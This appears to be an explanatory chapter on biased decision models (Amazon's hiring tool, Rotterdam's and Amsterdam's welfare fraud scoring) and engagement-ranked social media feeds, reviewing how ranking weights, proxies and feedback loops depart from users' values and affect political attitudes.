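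By 2015 Amazon realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs gender-neutrally. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

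Dastin's sources were anonymous, and the article does not give error rates or specify which outcome the models learned to predict. It is also unclear whether any woman lost a job because of the tool. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, so it would also have failed an employer who cared only about skill.

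### Rotterdam's fraud scores

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. It scored about 30,000 people and selected those with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 a year. Some only had to produce documents, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayments. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed the model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, using the code, the model file and training data that the city had disclosed by accident.

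According to PS News (2023), the model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The investigations were a poor sample of welfare recipients. About half had the fraud label, compared with 21 per cent of people the city investigated at random. Only 52 of the people in the training data were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. Age nevertheless influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people received higher risk scores.

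The city chose people to investigate through random sampling, themed campaigns and the model's own scores. It retrained the model every year on the results of all three, which created a feedback loop. Nobody has measured how much the loop changed the scores.

To see what raised a score, the journalists made copies of the dataset that differed in one characteristic and ran them through the model. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone was recorded as speaking poor Dutch as when everyone was recorded as speaking good Dutch. It flagged a quarter more people when everyone was recorded as a woman than when everyone was recorded as a man. Compared with a single Dutch man, a profile combining the characteristics of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged.

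The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. In the city's evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, an outside reviewer, called it "essentially random guessing". Rotterdam changed the inputs four times and suspended the model in 2021, saying it could not eliminate the bias.

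Opinions differ on which inputs were unacceptable. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent commission accepts age and missed appointments as inputs but rejects gender, neighbourhood and low literacy. It recommends that cities combine profiling with expert judgement and random samples to break feedback loops, since a random sample lets a city learn about people its model would never have selected. It would also allow more profiling if the purpose were to help people correct their claims.

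### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, and tried to avoid such failures. The model would flag new welfare applications for investigation, a task caseworkers did by hand. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a higher proportion of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect.

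The city also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the developers removed several of them. In March 2022 it still advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The city continued the experiment and disbanded the council in 2024, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that presents the city's account. Benefit recipients may object to such systems however they are designed. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust in AI only slightly.

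The first version of Smart Check was biased against migrants, but the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
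| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads needless investigations evenly between groups. To do this, its data scientists reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. In tests, the difference between the two groups almost vanished. But the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for that.

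The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased while their success rate barely changed. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but the choice of threshold does not explain why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of the reversal, since there were so few applications.

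The city gives a more favourable account, reporting fewer false positives and better performance than the old method, but calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' figures also came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. In November 2023 the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The national Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

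### The comparison with caseworkers

Some of those involved thought the city had applied a double standard. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. The data scientist Loek Berkers, who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping the pilot was also a decision to return to a biased process.

Amsterdam had unusually good evidence for this reply because it had also tested its caseworkers for bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. Choosing between them therefore meant choosing which groups would be wrongly flagged more often. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests, but not in live use. The city could not compare the two on the same applications during the pilot because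 the model replaced the caseworkers' screening.

The results also suggest that a model does not always copy its institution's prejudices. Smart Check learned from investigations that caseworkers had started, yet its bias was the opposite of theirs. This may be because the label recorded whether an investigation was justified. If caseworkers sent too many blameless Dutch applicants to the investigators, a smaller share of the investigations into Dutch applicants would have found a problem, and the model would have learned that Dutch applicants were low-risk. Extra scrutiny raises a group's number of arrests, but it can lower the proportion of investigations that find a problem. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

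Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts have often allocated police unfairly, but argue that software makes the unfairness harder to challenge, because a computer's output may look scientific and neutral while a police chief can be expected to justify a decision. This objection applies less to Amsterdam, which made its model unusually open to inspection. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

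Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the cost of living and the paperwork that recipients face. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

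## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media feeds also learn from past decisions, in this case those of their users. Facebook, YouTube and X record what people click, watch, like, share and reply to. The companies call this behaviour *engagement* and treat it as evidence of what people want. For example, they take continued watching as a sign that someone likes what they see. Economists call this kind of inference *revealed preference*.

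Arvind Narayanan explains the appeal of engagement in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthy public debate, but a program cannot work out from any of these goals which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement provides feedback on every post the program shows. YouTube also had surveys and thumbs-up buttons, but its researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on viewing records because these were orders of magnitude more plentiful.

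### How a platform orders a feed

A fast, rough program first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each one, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Finally, a formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. *Engagement-based ranking* puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. For a user *u* and a post *i*, the version that Narayanan pieced together for Facebook has roughly this form:

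score(u, i) = a(u, i) × Σₖ wₖ · P(u takes action k | u sees i)

The weight *wₖ* is the number of points for action *k*, and *a* is a multiplier based on how close the user is to the person who posted. The model learns the probabilities from data, but engineers set the weights. The platform then makes smaller adjustments, for example to stop one prolific poster from filling the feed. The order matters because few people reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts.

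Suppose three posts compete for the top of someone's feed: a friend's photo of a new baby, a recipe, and a demand to ban cyclists from the town centre. A like is worth 1 point and a share is worth 2. The invented figures below compare the posts' scores when a reply is worth 2 points and when it is worth 30, leaving out the multiplier for closeness.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 2 | Score if a reply is worth 30 |
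|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0.26 (first) | 0.82 (second) |
| Recipe | 12% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.21 (second) | 0.35 (third) |
| Cycling ban | 3% | 2% | 5% | 0.17 (third) | 1.57 (first) |

The predictions have not changed, but the cycling post has gone from last to first. It ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than 5 points, even though the user has only a 5 per cent chance of replying. The formula also gives an insult as many points as a message of congratulations. If the platform doubles the scores of posts from close friends, the photo gets 1.64 and narrowly regains first place. Narayanan interprets Facebook's multiplier as a deliberate check on engagement, because without it a model would already have learned how often each user responds to friends.

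Real weights can be just as uneven. In August 2026 X published much of its ranking code along with the weights, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. According to Social Media Today, copying a post's link to share it earns about 20 points, 40 times as much as a like, and a reply earns about 5. Such figures date quickly. When Twitter, as X was then called, first released its formula in 2023, it kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them so often, Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

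Engineers usually choose between sets of weights with an A/B test, a randomised experiment on users that compares figures such as how many people open the app each day. These tests can detect when a feed puts people off within days, but they can easily miss slower effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Companies run year-long tests only for a few important decisions.

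### YouTube's changes of objective

Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Sexualised and misleading thumbnails, the still images that advertise a video, became ubiquitous. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, which counts an unclicked video as zero minutes and a video abandoned after one minute as one. If 10 in 100 people click on a video and leave after a minute, it averages 0.1 minutes of watch time per showing. If 4 in 100 click on another and stay for eight minutes, it averages 0.32. The new objective therefore penalised thumbnails that misled people into clicking on videos they soon abandoned.

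*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs YouTube's reasoning from its public statements and from interviews its executives gave for a management book. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, had urged colleagues to adopt "Watch time, and only watch time", reasoning that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. On that definition, no amount of viewing could count as evidence that people were unhappy. YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, and its engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2 per cent to watch time, finding about 150 in 2016.

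Optimising for watch time also had side effects. A former employee of YouTube, Facebook and Twitter recalls in Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022) that videos became longer for the sake of length and that racy thumbnails still drew clicks. This is one person's recollection, on the blog of a company that sells human-labelled data. Edelson writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025) that people tend to end intense experiences sooner, so platforms that maximise viewing time recommend blander material than those that reward comments and shares.

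YouTube did make exceptions to its watch-time target. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. This had cut watch time by half a per cent after three weeks, but by three months watch time in the test group had recovered and then risen. A company that judged the policy by watch time after three weeks would have reversed it.

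From 2015 YouTube also surveyed viewers about whether particular recommendations had satisfied them, and used the answers to adjust the system. Google, which owns YouTube, said in 2019 that people who watch for longer are not necessarily having a positive experience. A technical paper by its engineers that year described two groups of objectives, one for engagement and one for satisfaction. The satisfaction group included likes, which are also a form of behaviour, though more deliberate than continuing to watch. Stray found no public figures on whether viewers became more satisfied.

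### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". The company cited research suggesting that interacting with friends online can improve well-being, while passive scrolling can harm it. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company told investors that related changes to video recommendations had already reduced time spent by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day.

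Stray treats this as a rare case of a large company optimising for a proxy for well-being. According to the Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, Zuckerberg told investors that a panel of thousands of users reported which content they found most meaningful, and he called their answers the "ground truth" for the system. Facebook also surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction.

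Internal documents that became public in 2021, many leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, show a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company's point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. The system also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

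The change succeeded by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse. Data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares, which the new formula favoured.

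Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain about what the formula rewarded. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles on self-care and animals struggled to spread. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data scientists took the email seriously. An outside report in 2019 also found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

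Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, although parties may like to blame Facebook for their own tone. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

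*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes, on the theory that it signalled a stronger emotional response. A staff member warned that this could favour controversial posts and lead to more spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

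Users clicked the angry reaction only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added only about 2 billion points, so their effect must have been concentrated on the posts that provoked the most anger. Comments probably mattered more, because a single argument could produce dozens of them, each worth up to 30 points.

Facebook changed the formula in stages, and executives rejected some of the fixes that staff proposed.

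| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Reactions fall from 5 likes to 4 |
| April 2019 | Posts with disproportionately many angry reactions become eligible for demotion |
| Spring 2020 | For civic and health posts, Facebook reduces a boost based on how much people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment |
| 2020 | Reshares and all reactions fall to 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | Angry reactions fall to zero, while "love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

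Early tests of the spring 2020 change reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful" interactions. By then the company was protecting its proxy for well-being from a change that staff thought would benefit users. Lowering a post's score also did not reliably move it down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. A post with such a score would still appear at the top after Facebook halved it.

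After Facebook stopped giving weight to the angry reaction, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. In early 2021, however, the company trained a model on user surveys to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content but made people open the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one. Narayanan suspects that the cut to reshares backfired, because comments kept their high weight and divisive posts attract comments, though no disclosed document confirms this.

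A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That fairly answers anyone who blames the ranking change for those divisions, but the internal findings were about what the feed promoted and how publishers responded.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press the angry button to show dislike, although this would make Facebook show them more of what they disliked. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that behaviour can mislead a platform even if it only wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will move the bowl.

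In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, the item tempts it and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the session continues until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. If the user visits at all, the expected session length *T* and the reflective self's expected net benefit *S* are:

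E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items that the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user consumed even though the reflective self did not want them. The reflective self anticipates this and avoids the platform if the net benefit would be negative. With the invented values *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average. The platform then makes its content more tempting but no better.

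| Chance that an item tempts the impulsive self | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions nearly double in length while the user's benefit falls by 90%, and then the user leaves without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the content that maximises session length gives the user no net benefit.

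A platform could also reach an average of 19 items by making content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. With no temptation and *q* at about 0.947, the user would gain 19 instead of 1. An A/B test that measures only session length would give the same result in both cases.

Making content more tempting can benefit the user up to a point. Suppose that as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the value of each item also rises steadily from 2 to 2.4. The user's benefit then climbs from 10 to a peak of 11 at *p* = 0.5 before it falls, while sessions keep getting longer. Similarly, in the town library, the first recommender helped readers, but the second, which was optimised further for the same measure, did not.

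The model measures welfare by what users want on reflection. Some people would dispute this, since an evening of silly videos may be what a tired person needs. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much they will be tempted. This limits the harm in the model, because users quit before the platform makes them worse off overall. People who underestimate their impulses could keep returning even though the platform makes them worse off.

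The experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* supports the distinction between the two selves. It compared recommendations based on what people choose with recommendations based on what they ideally want. People were more likely to accept the choice-based recommendations and enjoyed them more, but afterwards felt their time had been less well spent. They were also less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

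Users can try to retrain a feed by ignoring what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to examine when this works. In the simplest case, the algorithm can offer a tempting item or a more rewarding one, and it shows whichever produces more engagement. If the tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and the rewarding one for four, the user has to refuse the tempting item more than 60 per cent of the time before the rewarding one produces more engagement. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that the algorithm in effect trains the rest.

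A signal that takes users a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly shorten the required horizon, because users can then object to an item without having to refuse it. Twitter's 2023 formula used a similar signal, giving a high weight to the predicted chance that a user would click "not interested".

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds a reason why prediction itself favours impulsive behaviour. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more consistent from person to person, so a model learns to predict them more easily. The resulting feed provokes more such reactions, which become new training data. Lerman uses this mechanism to explain both political hostility and poor mental health among teenagers. It is a plausible common cause, but Lerman proposes it as a framework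 without testing it, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems.

### Effects of people and algorithms together

Narayanan argues that many such effects emerge from the interaction between the algorithm and human nature, and warns against attributing them to either alone. Some people, for example, attribute negativity on Twitter to its users, and others to an algorithm that rewards it. In the Polish case, the party wrote the attacks, its followers chose to comment on them, and Facebook's weights gave the attacks a larger audience because of those comments.

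A popularity ranking can have large effects even without a model of each user. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, a site listed songs by unknown artists in order of downloads, and participants rated them. A few songs dominated, but different ones became popular in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Small changes can also have disproportionate effects. In one of Narayanan's simulations, making people 10 per cent less likely to see a post barely affected its reach, but making them 20 per cent less likely cut it tenfold.

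Researchers have tried to isolate the algorithm's contribution, for instance in audits of Twitter and X, but Narayanan thinks researchers are far from fully explaining these feedback loops. A platform's own A/B tests have a deeper limitation, because they are valid only if the treatment of one group does not affect the other. If a new set of weights makes politicians more abusive, people with the old weights have the same politicians, so comparing the two groups may show no difference.

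## How far engagement-ranked feeds depart from what users value

X offers its users two feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts they follow, while an algorithm picks and orders the posts in "For You", largely by predicted engagement. Researchers can collect both feeds through a browser extension, without the company's cooperation, and see which posts the algorithm promotes. If they also ask users what they care about, they can measure how well the promoted posts match the answers.

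### Personal values and the "For You" feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They surveyed how much each participant cared about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in each post. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to be promoted.

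They compared people's values with the algorithm's using a rank correlation. Put the *n* values in order of importance to a person, put them in order again by how strongly the algorithm promotes them, and let *dᵢ* be the difference between value *i*'s two positions. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In an invented example with four values, a user ranks caring first, then tolerance, tradition and power, while the algorithm's order is tradition, tolerance, power and caring. Taken in the user's order, the ranks differ by 3, 0, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 14, which gives a ρ of −0.4.

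The table gives the average correlations for the two parties.

| Participants' values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they think it promotes | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

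People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but among those accounts' posts, the algorithm slightly favours the ones that match those values less. Across all participants, the correlation between their values and those in the posts it promotes was −0.15. This correlation is weak, and the algorithm is selecting from posts that already lean towards the user's values, so the resulting feed may still match them to some extent. The figure also excludes posts that "For You" adds from accounts the user doesn't follow. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

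The algorithm gave the largest boost to posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for nature. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had suggested that engagement may favour individualistic values. The results only partly support this, because tradition and security are collective values, and posts about self-enhancement, an individualistic value, were also demoted.

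Epstein and colleagues think replies explain the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to content that did not. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This may create a feedback loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts like it. Republicans may be less prone to this loop because the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform were closer to their values.

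The study did not test this explanation with an experiment, and the data on replies are thin. The team recorded 961 engagements with labelled posts from 149 participants. If 6.8 per cent were replies, there were only about 65. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates the result by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, when likes and reposts went mainly to content in line with their values.

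Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, accepted part of the diagnosis. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger, but that the algorithm no longer favoured replies in the same way. The company had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure. In the weights X published the same month, a reply still counted about ten times as much as a like.

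### Asking users about each tweet

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for an earlier audit, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then showed the user both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility to the other side.

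The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
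| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement timeline would be angrier than about 68 per cent of chronological tweets and more partisan than 59 per cent. The team also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content, with similar results.

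Engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking at giving people tweets they wanted, but it did worse with political tweets. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranking kept people on the site longer, so a company that looked only at time spent would have seen an improvement. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that companies keep the algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, which were the other three emotions the survey covered.

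Comparing the algorithmic feed with a chronological timeline separates the algorithm's effect from that of users' decisions about whom to follow. The separation is imperfect because people often follow accounts the algorithm showed them earlier. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only a single point in time.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) seems to contradict the finding that X's algorithm works against Democrats' values. It found that Twitter amplified tweets from far-left users' far-left friends by 22 per cent, though with only 51 such users, the plausible range is 5 to 43 per cent. Both findings could be right, since an algorithm could favour a user's political allies and still pick out their angriest tweets. The platform also changed between the studies.

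Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It showed fewer attacks on the user's own side and about as many on the other side. It did not significantly improve how users felt about their opponents.

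A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore shield people from disagreement. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" would be a frightening result. The risk may be smaller on a real platform, which can choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil ones from the other side. Even with only 20 tweets, breaking ties in favour of less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side.

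### Effects on political attitudes

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a feed changes people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

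Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched also became less favourable to Ukraine's president, and an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, even though this comparison had three times as many participants. Neither switch changed party loyalty or *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

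The algorithm showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones than the chronological feed did. It also showed 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. A shift to the right is not in itself a harm, and participants' well-being did not change. Losing more than half of the news posts is easier to consider harmful, at least for anyone who values an informed public.

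Academics collaborating with Meta found no such change in opinions in experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so on that measure Meta's ranking served them better than the chronological feed.

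Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the fear of echo chambers on 23,377 Facebook users. In the treatment group, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. People saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably. A third experiment reduced reshared content, which Facebook's formula had once favoured, and this did not change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

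### Why the results differ

The experiments on X and Meta's platforms are compatible, partly because an algorithm's effects can persist after it is turned off. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who turned the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Even in a chronological feed, they would then have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never turned it on. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so experiments that only remove it, as the Meta experiments did, will underestimate its influence. People who choose a chronological feed may also be unusual in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control, which could explain some of the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

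The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. About half the posts in the X study were political, whereas political content made up 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Changing the order of a Facebook feed therefore mostly affects posts about family news and hobbies.

The choice of outcome to measure also matters. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about their opponents just after reading a tweet, while the Meta studies measured general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. A reader angered by a tweet may have forgotten it by the next survey. Feelings about the parties also change more slowly than opinions about current news, and on X only the opinions changed.

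Some effects may have been too small to find. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the changes of opinion on X were between 0.08 and 0.12, so an effect of that size on Facebook could have gone unnoticed.

A newer experiment did find a change in affective polarisation, but it was smaller still. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users over six months. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable outlets. Taken together, they reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In the United States, that gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year. The researchers could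 change feeds only on desktop computers, so the effect might be larger if a platform also changed its mobile app.

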